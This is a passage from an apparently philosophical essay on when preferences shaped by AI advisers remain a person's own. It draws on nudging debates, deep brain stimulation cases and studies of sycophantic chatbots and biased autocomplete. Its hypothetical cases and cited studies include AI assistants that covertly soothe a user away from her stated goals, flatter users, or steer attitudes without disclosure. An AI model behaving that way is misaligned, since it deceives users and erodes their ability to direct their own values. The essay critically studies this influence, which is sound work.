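His solution is for the adviser to reason with her, which allows it to challenge her but not to overrule her. It might ask whether she ever held the value, what she was feeling when she rejected the advice, and whether she had lived up to similar demands before. She doesn't have to prove that eating meat is right, only explain why the adviser should believe that her aspirations have changed. An abrupt, important and poorly explained change needs more explanation than a small one. If the conversation settles nothing, the adviser leaves its models as they are for now.

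Lang acknowledges that people can be wrong about themselves in both directions. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong, so acting against one's stated values can be wiser than following them. Christman discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is in love with his cousin Sue but persuades himself, on reflection, that he feels only a friend's concern. An adviser that asked Jude to explain himself might get a fluent but mistaken answer, and asking for reasons also favours people who are good at giving them.

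The problem is bigger when the adviser caused the shift. Lang recognises that users may trust an AI too much, so that a false claim about what they value comes true because they believe it. He suggests that the adviser should influence people cautiously by default and let them choose how it interacts with them. But he reserves the hardest questions for abrupt changes. An AI that talks to someone every day is more likely to change her gradually and to give her good explanations along the way. When anyone asks her what changed, she may have a well-rehearsed answer that she got from the adviser. The adviser should at least tell her about its part in the change, and it would be better if somebody else asked the questions.

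### Influence that nobody wants to stop

Finley could have closed the app on any evening but never wanted to. It isn't clear how much the ability to stop is worth when the influence removes the wish to stop.

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses a mild example of Mele's. Carl has promised himself to eat no snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator gives him an extra urge to have one, and he gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for those snacks depends on whether his urges came from the manipulator or arose in the normal way, since he could have resisted either kind. That seems right about Carl. But the urges don't change his commitment, so he can still see each snack as a lapse. If a recommender or a companion gradually changed the commitment itself, he would no longer see snacking as something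 to resist.

In discussing addiction, Weimer takes from Mele the case of an addiction specialist who decides, after careful thought, to become addicted to heroin to study the experience. Later she realises that the experiment is too dangerous, but she can't get rid of her desire for heroin. She directed the change, but she no longer controls whether she keeps the result. Weimer then imagines another specialist who has the willpower and the treatment she would need to quit if she decided to. Her craving keeps her from ever thinking clearly about whether she should, so her ability to quit is of no use to her.

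He concludes that a person must be able to recognise when new information gives her reason to drop a desire, and to act on that reason. She needn't be able to drop the desire at will. Martin Luther supposedly said that he could do no other, and we don't usually think this made his convictions less his own. We might think they were less his own if someone had shown him good evidence that the biblical passages he relied on were forgeries and he had been unable to take it in.

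By this standard, never wanting to give up jazz doesn't count against Finley's love of it. Happily married people may never want to leave their spouses, either. It would matter if Finley were losing sleep and friends over the videos and couldn't see those losses as a reason to cut down.

### Upbringing and the capacity to reflect

Nobody directs her own upbringing, since small children acquire a language, a diet and often a religion before they can assess any of them. If a person's values were her own only when she had directed the process that formed them, her first values would not be her own, and she would have nothing of her own with which to direct later changes. Ammann leaves parenting and education for future work, but they matter here because every later choice depends on them.

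Christman's test works better here, since an adult can look back on a strict childhood and keep the values it gave her. According to a review of his book *The Politics of Persons*, he doesn't even require that people be able to revise their deepest commitments. Weimer's standard is more demanding and seems better for judging both parents and AI systems. Parents have to give a child some values, but they can also leave her able to question those values when she is older. If a person acquired values before she could direct anything, her later ability to question them has to substitute for the kind of direction Daniel exercised.

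An AI might shape that ability too. Suppose a girl talks over every decision with an AI from the age of ten, and learns from it what counts as a good reason. She grows up thoughtful and articulate, but takes it for granted that the option that upsets her least is best, because the AI always treated it that way. Weimer points out that a manipulator can leave his victim's capacity to reflect intact and still make the values he implants so central that she judges everything else by them and seldom thinks to examine them.

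Seeing how she responds when a friend or a book gives her a strong argument against what she has learned would reveal more than counting how often she disagrees with the AI, because good advice also produces agreement. This check requires that she still has friends and reads books, and whoever runs it has to decide which arguments are strong. The comparison with an election fails here, because voters on opposing sides can usually agree on how to count ballots, while two selves who learned to reason from different teachers may not agree on what a fair argument is. Looking at the process therefore settles the easier cases, such as Elsa's, but doesn't avoid every dispute about values.

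A preference that a person developed with an AI's help can still be authentic. A pupil whose AI tutor taught her to enjoy mathematics can have as good a claim to her new interest as one who had a human teacher. She must have done the learning herself, from honest explanations and with some idea of what the tutor was trying to do. She should be willing to keep the interest when she learns how the tutor encouraged it, including anything the company stood to gain. She must also still be able to notice and act on good reasons to spend her time on something else. On this view, unlike the no-influence view, her enjoyment can count fully. If the tutor had relied on flattery, her claim would be weaker, though she might still make the interest her own later.

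### How Alice came to change

Alice was directing a change when she asked for help with eating better. The assistant then took her in a different direction without telling her. She could have stopped using it at any time, but she couldn't correct an influence she had no reason to suspect. On Ammann's account, the change was largely illegitimate, even if Alice would have given up on her diet anyway and is content now.

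Her new preference may still be hers, or become hers. The assistant should explain how it came to soothe her and ask why her health matters less to her than it did. Suppose she answers that guilt never helped her eat better, that she understands the risks and that she would rather enjoy her food. She then has her own reason for the preference and doesn't disown it, so the assistant should order the burger. If she can only say that she stopped thinking about her health, the assistant should offer the encouragement she originally asked for before it orders anything. She may decline, and the choice of dinner is still hers. But even if she keeps the preference, she never agreed to the soothing that produced it.

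## Whether approval produced by the influence counts as evidence

Suppose Alice learns how her assistant came to soothe her, thinks about it for a week and says she is glad it did. People often accept this sort of testimony, and they also rely on it in advance. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing one evening between working on a paper and going to a movie. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. This was good reasoning because she would be glad for the reason that working was the better option. Alice's gladness may show only that the soothing worked.

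### Glad either way

In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus that would endanger a child conceived too soon, but she would love whichever child she had. Harman's original case concerns a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl can truthfully say that if she conceived now, she would be glad she had. But if she waited until her twenties, she would have a different child, love him and be glad she had waited. An argument from what she would later be glad about therefore supports both conceiving now and waiting.

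Sunstein's Mary, who would be content with whichever health plan she started on, has the same problem with less at stake. Sunstein pairs her with Thomas, who is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. Thomas has the operation if his doctor recommends it and stresses what he could lose without it, but declines if the doctor advises against it and stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein expects him to be happy, and possibly grateful, either way.

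Approval that would follow any outcome can't help anyone choose between outcomes. The usual rule for weighing evidence makes this exact. To judge whether an influence helped or harmed someone, start with the odds that it helped, before hearing from her, and multiply them by

P(she approves | it helped) / P(she approves | it harmed).

If she is equally likely to approve whether the influence helped or harmed her, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her approval is no evidence that it helped. Suppose instead that soothing wins approval from 95 per cent of the people it helps and 90 per cent of the people it harms. Starting from even odds, a user's approval raises the chance that it helped her from 50 per cent to about 51 per cent, while her disapproval lowers it to about 33 per cent. When an influence makes almost everyone approve, a complaint is much more informative than praise. This helps to explain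 why Sunstein's test is better at ruling nudges out than at choosing between them.

Harman thinks there is more wrong with the girl's reasoning. The girl can choose wrongly even though she would be glad either way, because her life would go much better if she waited. Asking which choice would make her more glad doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will find it unbearable to imagine the child not existing, whereas if she doesn't, she will feel only the milder gladness of having been sensible. An AI that aimed for the most enthusiastic approval would persuade her to have the child.

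Harman's own explanation is that a preference can be reasonable later without being reasonable now. The young mother's love for her son makes it reasonable for her to be glad that he exists, but before she conceives there is nobody for her to love. The same can happen when only a person's character changes. Someone who is quite happy to be lazy and to challenge authority may join the army reserves and come to value toughness and respect for authority. On Harman's view, that later approval is not a good reason to join.

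She lists some of the facts that undermine an argument from future gladness. The gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may also come from love for a particular person, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. If the conspiracy theories are false, Bob's approval after the influence probably rests on misleading evidence. Alice may know all the facts and still be unable to identify with a version of herself who minds about burgers.

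### A good life all the same

Deborah could answer that she isn't offering her love as evidence of anything. She adores her child and wouldn't exchange her life, and she could say that this life is good however she came by it. Harman agrees that such love is reasonable, and not only because a mother is better off feeling it. Some theories of well-being go further and hold that a good life consists in getting what one wants. Harman notes that, if this is right, Deborah's satisfied desires would help to make her choice right, rather than merely being evidence that it was.

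This is a sound reply about the life Deborah now has, and a good reason not to treat her as deluded. But the Deborah who waited would also have a child she adored, without the risk of cancer. Attachment would make both lives good, so the choice between them has to depend on their other differences. This problem matters even more for AI. A parent becomes attached to whichever child arrives, but a sufficiently persuasive system might attach its users to many different lives, including the ones that make its owner the most money. Each user could then truthfully say her life was good, but it would still be unclear why the system should have led her to that life rather than another.

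### Reasons on request

Perhaps approval deserves more weight if the person can give reasons for it. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) discusses an example from the philosopher John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist considers a treatment, such as shock therapy, that would make a patient exchange one philosophical belief for another. Rawls thinks the patient's later acceptance of the treatment would be irrelevant to whether it was justified. If we asked the psychiatrist why she would accept it, he could only cite the treatment itself, which explains her acceptance but doesn't justify treating her.

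Howard thinks this is too quick, because everyone's values have causes. The patient's acceptance counts for little if the treatment simply implanted it. But she may have developed new values over time that she can defend without mentioning the treatment, as a child who dreaded piano lessons may grow up to value being able to play. In that case, her acceptance is more than an effect of what the psychiatrist did.

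But people can easily give reasons for choices they didn't make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants caught no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they generally explained the choice as if they had made it, sometimes citing features that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

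Secretly reversing people's answers can also change their political opinions lastingly. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues asked 140 people about political issues, then secretly reversed some of their answers. The participants corrected only about half of the reversals. Their attitudes shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still present a week later. It was considerably larger among those who had also argued for the false answers. A second experiment with 232 people found the same, though the same team ran it.

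A preference between two strangers' faces is very different from a core value, and people who catch half of the altered answers can't be led to endorse just anything. Still, a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the reasons came before the preference. Asking for an explanation may also strengthen the preference, so an assistant that asks Alice why she cares less about her health than she used to could reinforce the change it is trying to examine.

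### What users approve of

Approval of AI advice can rise as the advice gets worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. On a seven-point scale, those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those whose chatbot didn't, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. Yet they rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and their likelihood of returning to it about 13 per cent higher.

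The experiments had no neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies for agreement. Part of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. Nobody had judged who was right in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right to see their own conduct more favorably. In the imagined disputes, though, people preferred the flattering reply even though it contradicted a clear consensus. The researchers didn't report whether anyone later regretted taking the advice.

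An assistant can also change what people do without improving their opinion of it. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three comparable pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance. For half of the participants, it adapted its arguments to their values and circumstances, using the same evidence as for the others. In that half, 59.2 per cent reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35 per cent of the others, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled. Participants who received the adapted arguments felt more influenced, but the researchers detected no difference in how correct, trustworthy or likeable the two groups found the AI, although a study of this size could have missed a small difference. Even so, a company that tracked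 only user ratings would have seen little sign of the personalisation's effect.

Most people who write with AI suggestions don't notice the influence. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as the death penalty while an AI suggested how to finish their sentences. Their stated attitudes moved towards the position built into the suggestions, both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch, which used assistants biased in opposite directions on whether social media is good for society. Its more than 1,500 participants were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with their assistant as people who wrote without one, and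 were also more likely to say they held its opinion. Some of them were therefore in much the same position as Mary, and would have sincerely reported the opposite view if the researchers had given them the other assistant.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. But some users later regretted sending personal messages the AI had written, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

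The study doesn't follow the same users over time, so it doesn't show that people approve first and regret it later. Those who gave a thumbs-up may have stayed happy, and Sharma and colleagues allow that the ratings could reflect a robust wish to defer to the AI. Regret is also an imperfect signal, because somebody who disowns a message to her partner may mainly regret how the partner took it.

Most of this evidence concerns opinions and behaviour rather than values. A person can rank a stock differently or refuse to apologise without acquiring new values, though an opinion about the death penalty may be closer to a value. Sharma and colleagues define values as deeper principles that guide a person across situations, and they measured whether a conversation could lead someone to judge or act against her values, not whether those values had changed. The earlier chatbot experiment on moral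 judgments is more relevant, but it lasted only two weeks. Core values may well be harder to change than opinions. But if an AI did change them, approval would probably be an even worse guide than it is for opinions and behaviour, because the person would judge the change by her new values.

### Testing approval

One way to test whether Alice's approval counts as evidence is to change the conditions and see whether it lasts. The first step is to tell her what happened, as in Christman's test. If she is appalled, her approval depended on her not knowing, and the company can't cite it. But she might overreact. A pupil who discovers that her tutor flattered her could give up mathematics even though she had come to enjoy it.

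If Alice still approves after hearing why her assistant came to soothe her, her approval is weaker evidence than it looks. Telling participants about the writing assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce its effect on their attitudes, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who believed that a reply came from an AI trusted it less than people who believed it came from a human, but it affected their judgment just as much. Rahman and colleagues' participants felt the influence and were still swayed by it. These disclosures told people much less than Alice would learn, so a fuller account might do more. But a company can't assume that telling users about an influence cancels it.

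A period away from the assistant tests whether a person's approval depends on continued use. If Alice's guilt returns after a month without it, its reassurance was probably keeping her content. If she stays content, she no longer needs the reassurance, but the change could still have been a bad one. The false political answers and the chatbot's influence on moral judgments both still affected people well after the sessions ended. Approval can also fade when the change was good, as when someone stops enjoying beneficial exercise after her trainer leaves. And if a lonely man is miserable during his first week without a companion chatbot, he depends on it but may not approve of what it did to him.

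Restoring the options that the influence hid or removed is a better test when those options still exist. The assistant could go back to encouraging Alice for a few months, with her agreement, and then ask which arrangement she prefers. But she may simply prefer whichever one she tried last. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sugden making this point about Thomas. If the doctor talks Thomas into the operation, and shortly before it he reads a medical website that stresses the risks, he may wish he had refused. Sugden concludes that Thomas's judgment can't determine the context in which he should choose, because his judgment depends on the context. The test can show that a preference is unstable, but not which version to follow. It also can't bring back friends who have moved on, or the other child that Deborah might have had.

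Alice could also talk to somebody who gains nothing from her answer, such as a doctor or an old friend. This would show whether she still approves after hearing arguments the assistant never gave her, and a good adviser can describe the life she didn't get. But having no financial stake doesn't make an adviser impartial. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses about parenthood because they are glad their own children exist. Other contented users of the same assistant might be unreliable for a similar reason. People can also be wrong about who is impartial. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the flattering chatbot objective or fair, and the more objective an adviser seemed, the more its flattery affected them. Even an honest adviser may disapprove only because their values differ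 from Alice's.

Failing one of these tests is usually more informative than passing it. Deborah would pass them all, except perhaps restored options, which nobody can offer her. She knew about the virus from the start, her love for her child would survive a month apart, and no friend could talk her out of it. Her approval is genuine, but it still gives her no reason to have conceived early. Passing the tests can show that an influence no longer sustains someone's approval, but not that she would have disapproved of the alternative.

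Howard proposes that the prediction that someone will reasonably be glad of what we do to her helps to justify it only if she would also reasonably have regretted our not doing it. His example is an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. With sound legs, the boy would presumably have been glad of those too, and his gladness wouldn't have looked like making the best of an injury. So the clown's gratitude can't justify the injury. Harman is less sure that the comparison always works, because a person might reasonably regret the option that was in fact better for her, though Harman leaves open whether this ever happens. For example, Alice might be healthier after a year of nagging from her assistant and still wish it hadn't nagged her.

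The company could roughly make this comparison by randomly assigning consenting users to be soothed or encouraged, then asking both groups a year later whether they were glad. If the soothed users were glad and the encouraged ones reasonably wished they had been soothed instead, that would be some evidence for soothing. If both groups were glad, their approval wouldn't show which approach was better, even if the soothed users were more enthusiastic, and the company would have to look at something else, such as their health.

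## Whether the no-influence baseline is arbitrary

If Alice's approval can't show that her assistant treated her well, it seems natural to ask what she would have wanted if the assistant had never influenced her. We can't find this out in practice, but even if a perfect simulator could report it day by day, we would still need a reason to give those preferences any authority. The uninfluenced Alice is only one of many people Alice might have become, and critics can object to singling her out on at least four grounds.

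### Four comparisons and two verdicts

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a policy of doing nothing, but other baselines are available.

Suppose Ines, an accountant, talks to an AI careers adviser for a year, comes to want to be a nurse and retrains. She now scores nursing at 7 out of 10 and accountancy at 4. The simulator also outputs the scores she would have given each career after a year with something else in the AI's place.

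| What Ines has instead of the AI | Nursing | Accountancy | Her verdict on the change of career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 6 | Against |
| Job adverts picked at random | 6 | 5 | In favour |
| A rival AI that accountancy firms pay for | 1 | 9 | Against |
| A human careers adviser | 8 | 4 | In favour |

The verdict depends on the baseline even though every figure is known exactly. Averaging the four selves doesn't help much, because somebody still has to decide which selves to include. Accountancy leads by 1.5 points on average across all four, but if we leave out the rival AI because it was biased, nursing leads by two thirds of a point across the other three.

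A company could take advantage of a baseline set by other chatbots. If every chatbot on the market flatters its users, none of them has much influence compared with the others. A baseline of "nothing" is ambiguous, though it sounds more neutral. It could mean that Ines alone had no AI adviser, or that her friends, colleagues and employer had none either, and she might have turned out quite differently in those two cases. Some systems also can't do nothing. A recommender has to put something on the screen, even if it chooses at random.

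### Influences that came before the AI

The Ines who never used an AI adviser still had other influences. Her parents may have thought nursing was beneath her, and years of advertising may have shaped her idea of a successful life. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who refuse to take preferences about work, care and risk at face value, because unequal power between groups systematically shapes those preferences.

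The problem is worse for Joan, who became a pharmacist because the only hospital that could train her as a surgeon refused to train women. Suppose an AI adviser tells her that another hospital will now take her, and her old ambition returns. Without the AI, she would have stayed content with pharmacy, and that contentment is the kind of adaptive preference Elster worried about. If we judge the AI by the preferences she would have had without it, the first hospital's policy still limits what anyone may do for her. Terlazzo argues that pharmacy may now be better for Joan, which is a reason not to push her into surgery but doesn't justify keeping the news from her.

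Going further back in time doesn't solve this. If we imagine Ines without her parents, her school and the advertising as well as the AI, we eventually reach someone with no preferences worth consulting, because a child whom nobody influenced wouldn't even have a language. A defender of the baseline could remove only the bad influences, so that Ines keeps her father's love of numbers and loses his contempt for nurses. But the defender would then need a way to tell good influences from bad, and could apply it directly to the AI's influence without imagining another Ines.

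### Looking for the preference underneath

Economists met a related problem when they tried to justify nudges. If people take cake when the cake is at the front of the cafeteria and fruit when the fruit is, it is unclear which they really prefer. One answer is that they prefer whatever they would choose if they were free of bias. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object that this assumes an "inner rational agent", a consistent chooser who is trapped inside each person's faulty psychology and whose preferences don't depend on context. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, sets out their critique and accepts it. ("Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.)

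The research behind nudging found that people often make up their preferences as they choose. If so, an economist who "purifies" someone's preferences is inventing a ranking where none existed. Dold and Schubert (2018), in *Toward A Behavioral Foundation of Normative Economics*, add that the theory does not describe the inner agent's psychology. It explains people's mistakes in detail, but not how the agent inside them avoids making any.

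This critique applies most directly to the better-informed self, who closely resembles an inner Econ. The no-influence self is only an ordinary person in different circumstances, so the simulator can report what she would say, but it can't show that her answer is more truly Ines's than the one Ines gives now. Her answer may also depend on how the simulator words the question. Kanwal and Tran mention the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, though the probabilities are the same.

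How much the choice of baseline matters depends on the preference. Hausman gives the example of a long-standing vegetarian, who is unlikely to order a steak however the menu looks. But when she chooses among unfamiliar vegetarian dishes at a Chinese restaurant, she may invent her ranking on the spot, and a different font on the menu might have changed it. For a preference as firm as her vegetarianism, most baselines will give the same answer.

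The economists Bernheim and Rangel turn this kind of agreement into a rule. As Dold and Schubert describe it, one option counts as better than another only if the person prefers it in every context. Applying the rule to Ines's four possible selves doesn't settle whether she should have changed career. Dold and Schubert also doubt that disagreement between a person's rankings is always a problem, since the person may have changed how they live or what they value.

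### Doing without the inner agent

Hausman still thinks many nudges are justified. He describes a friend, a borderline diabetic, who eats two helpings of chocolate mousse at dinner and regrets it the next morning. She had no false beliefs about the mousse, so at the table she preferred to eat it. We can call this a mistake by her own standards only if we decide that her morning preference is the real one. Hausman admits that she might instead be an epicure still repressed by a strict upbringing.

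Hausman therefore drops her own judgment as the standard and calls the second helping a mistake because it was likely to harm her. Similarly, a cafeteria owner needs to know only that fruit is healthier than mousse, that health is good for people, and that mousse has no other important benefit. These rules of thumb have exceptions, and Hausman considers them a questionable basis for coercion. But they are enough to justify putting the fruit at the front, because anyone who wants the mousse can still take it.

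Hausman credits Sugden with the objection that such rules can't justify a policy without an account of well-being. Hausman concedes that the rules leave the hard philosophical questions unanswered, but thinks a cafeteria owner can act without answering them. This is convincing for desserts, and it gives Alice's assistant a good reason to encourage her to eat well. It doesn't help Ines, because there is no rule of thumb for whether an accountant should become a nurse. Hausman's argument also relies on nudges being weak. A persuasive AI can leave every option open and still talk someone out of wanting the alternatives, so the freedom to choose them protects that person much less.

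Sugden's own proposal, as Dold and Schubert explain, is to judge markets and policies by the opportunities they give people, whether or not people's preferences are consistent. This standard would count against an AI adviser that hid jobs from Ines, but not against one that showed her every job and gradually changed which ones she wanted.

In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2022) look for preferences that people have reached by trying things out. They imagine someone who wants to be an astronaut, so she joins a gymnastics club and takes a course in astrochemistry. She loves the course but keeps finding excuses to skip the gym. If skipping it makes her miserable, becoming an astronaut may still be the right goal, and she may need to work harder or switch to swimming. If she doesn't mind, a research job on the ground might suit her better. Fabian and Dold argue that preferences formed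 through repeated choice and feedback are stable enough to justify nudges that support them.

If Ines volunteered on a ward before retraining, her new preference has this kind of support, whatever she would have wanted without the AI. But the process depends on honest feelings, including the discomfort of falling short of a goal. Alice's assistant soothed away her guilt, which was part of the feedback she needed to find out whether she still cared about her health.

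### Influence that people ask for

People often use an AI tutor or a therapy chatbot because they want to change. Kanwal and Tran observe that schools and other institutions deliberately cultivate fairness, self-control and tolerance, and that health services consider it proper to try to change people's preferences about smoking.

In these cases, the no-influence self is the person whom the help was supposed to change. The strict variant would forbid the help, and the natural-shifts objective might give it little credit, as with the pupil whose AI tutor taught her to enjoy mathematics. If a patient would have remained convinced that she didn't deserve friends, her no-influence self might see little value in therapy that made her want some.

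The no-influence standard is also too lenient toward an AI that neglects people. Suppose a therapy chatbot makes pleasant conversation while its user becomes steadily more withdrawn, as she would have without it. The chatbot has not influenced her preferences, so it meets the standard, even though a human therapist who did the same would be failing at the job.

### Asking the patient with the stimulation off

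Doctors can sometimes come close to meeting the no-influence self. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in a patient's brain. It is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease, and researchers are testing it for several psychiatric disorders. It occasionally changes a patient's personality or desires, but doctors can turn it down or off and ask the patient what they want.

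*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who had received brain stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease for three years. The stimulation made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and lost the capacity to make his own decisions. Doctors adjusted the device, but no setting gave him both a sound mind and adequate movement. He could live in a nursing home, lucid and bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about. The doctors asked him to choose while he was unstimulated and competent. He chose the stimulation, and they had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished.

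The unstimulated man had the authority to decide because he was competent, and he chose a life in which he would not be competent. A rule that protected him by forbidding any departure from his unstimulated condition would have overridden that choice. Respecting the choice resembles Dworkin's precedent autonomy more than deference to a no-influence self.

Philosophers disagree about what his choice involved. Felicitas Kraemer distinguishes respect for a patient's autonomy, meaning mental competence, from respect for the patient's authenticity, and argues that the two can conflict. *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014) disputes her proposal. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) reports that Kraemer thinks the decision had less to do with autonomy than with authenticity, whereas Walter Glannon discusses it in terms of autonomy.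 Richter finds this somewhat speculative because Kraemer's conclusions rest on one patient's testimony.

Switching off the current shows what the man wants now without stimulation, but not what he would have wanted if he had never had the operation. He had lived with the device for three years and may have had debts that he wouldn't otherwise have had. His illness had also left him with two bad options. So even when doctors can question an unstimulated patient, they have to decide which comparison matters and how far to trust a choice that his circumstances have shaped.

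Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, consider a hypothetical patient who welcomes her new desires while stimulated but is horrified by them when the effect wears off. They say that siding with the stimulated patient on the grounds that her refusal comes from her illness needs further justification. Calling the value she places on thinness a symptom doesn't by itself show that it isn't hers.

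Maslen and colleagues advise doctors to consider how stable a patient's preferences are over time, both on and off stimulation, instead of looking for the true self. They don't simply favor the preferences the patient has off stimulation either. Many people with anorexia already shift between wanting to gain weight and panicking at the thought of it, so switching off the device may not reveal one settled set of wishes.

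The off state can still be a useful check. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, discuss a 70-year-old man whose stimulation gave him unwanted sexual urges that he couldn't control. Because he still disapproved of the urges, he could decide whether relief from Parkinson's symptoms was worth having them. They contrast him with a patient who becomes apathetic under stimulation and agrees to continue because she no longer cares about its effects, including the apathy. They give her agreement much less weight, especially if she objects when the device is off. Alice's case resembles the apathetic patient's, because the assistant changed how much Alice cares about the things that might make her object.

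But Pugh and colleagues admit they have no easy answer when a patient has two coherent sets of values. She can't choose between them without using values from one of the sets.

Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, are more optimistic about using the switch. They distinguish a treatment's effects on whether a patient can make decisions from its effects on which option she picks, and argue that doctors should use the device's reversibility to obtain more authentic preferences. This seems right when a patient is competent in only one state. When she is competent in both, doctors can use the switch to find out that her preferences conflict, but not to resolve the conflict.

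Patients don't consistently favour being off stimulation. *Becoming more oneself?* (De Haan and colleagues, 2017) reports that people who had stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder were especially concerned with whether it had made them more or less themselves. According to *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, some thought it had helped them become more themselves, while others reported changes that felt alien. A patient who thinks her illness kept her from being herself has little reason to defer to the wishes she has without stimulation.

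Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, note that divorce and bereavement also change how people understand themselves. They think it matters less whether deep brain stimulation changes a patient's identity than whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. This test allows for good changes, but it relies on the patient's later judgment, which the stimulation may have altered. De Haan and colleagues are more cautious, because becoming more like the person one wants to be is not the same as becoming more oneself.

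Sometimes the stakes are too low for it to matter whether the baseline is arbitrary. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a 60-year-old patient who suddenly developed a distinct preference for Johnny Cash after receiving stimulation. Comparing the patient's tastes with and without stimulation could show that the device caused the preference, but that wouldn't give anyone a reason to take away the patient's Johnny Cash albums.

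### Measuring what the AI is responsible for

A defender of the baseline can accept this and say that it is meant to measure what the AI did. If the careers company says that Ines would have gone into nursing anyway, the simulator's report on Ines without the AI refutes that claim. For this purpose, the simulated Ines doesn't have to be wise or free of earlier influences. A driver who breaks the leg of a man with a limp is responsible for the break but not the limp. Likewise, the AI is not responsible for what Ines's parents taught her about nurses.

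This reply answers the objection about earlier influences, as long as we use the comparison only to assign responsibility. It also allows for good influence, since an AI tutor can be responsible for a pupil's love of mathematics and deserve credit for it. We need a separate standard to judge whether the change was good. The EU's ban on manipulative AI has this structure, since a changed decision is only one of its conditions.

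In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues used the preference changes that random recommendations would produce as a baseline of probably safe changes. They proposed flagging recommenders whose effects differed greatly from this baseline for further investigation. They accepted that their list of safe changes was incomplete, so the method would sometimes penalise a harmless recommender. They also said they didn't want a system that actively tried to keep people's preferences fixed.

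Having several baselines is not a serious problem here if everyone says which one they are using. Compared with having no adviser, the AI moved Ines 6 points towards nursing, from preferring accountancy by 3 to preferring nursing by 3. Compared with a human adviser, it moved her 1 point away from nursing. Both figures are correct. The lack of context-free preferences matters more. If Ines's scores would change with the wording of the question, a difference of 1 point may reflect the wording more than the AI's effect. A large difference that persists however people ask her is much better evidence of that effect.

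### Removing a reason to change people

A baseline can also remove an AI's incentive to influence people. Path-specific objectives do this by calculating a system's reward from substitute preferences that its actions can't affect. Many countries protect judges' salaries so that politicians can't use them to punish or reward rulings, and the protection works even if the salary is a little too high or too low. Similarly, the substitute preferences serve their purpose as long as the AI can't affect them, whether or not they belong to Ines's true self.

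Several baselines would meet that condition, but the choice between them matters because the baseline preferences determine which advice earns the most reward. If the designer uses the preferences Ines would have had with the rival AI, the system earns the most by recommending accountancy. If the designer uses those she would have had with a human adviser, it earns the most by recommending nursing. Neither version gains anything by changing what she wants. The designer only meant to remove that incentive, but the choice of baseline also determines which preferences the advice serves.

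A designer can avoid some of this by not rewarding the system for getting Ines into any particular career. The reward could depend on whether the AI gave her accurate information and told her about the main alternatives. But in teaching and therapy, a system with no incentive to change preferences also has no incentive to cultivate a pupil's interest or help a patient want company again. For those uses, a designer would have to reward some changes deliberately and justify each one.

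### Choosing the comparison by what the AI owed

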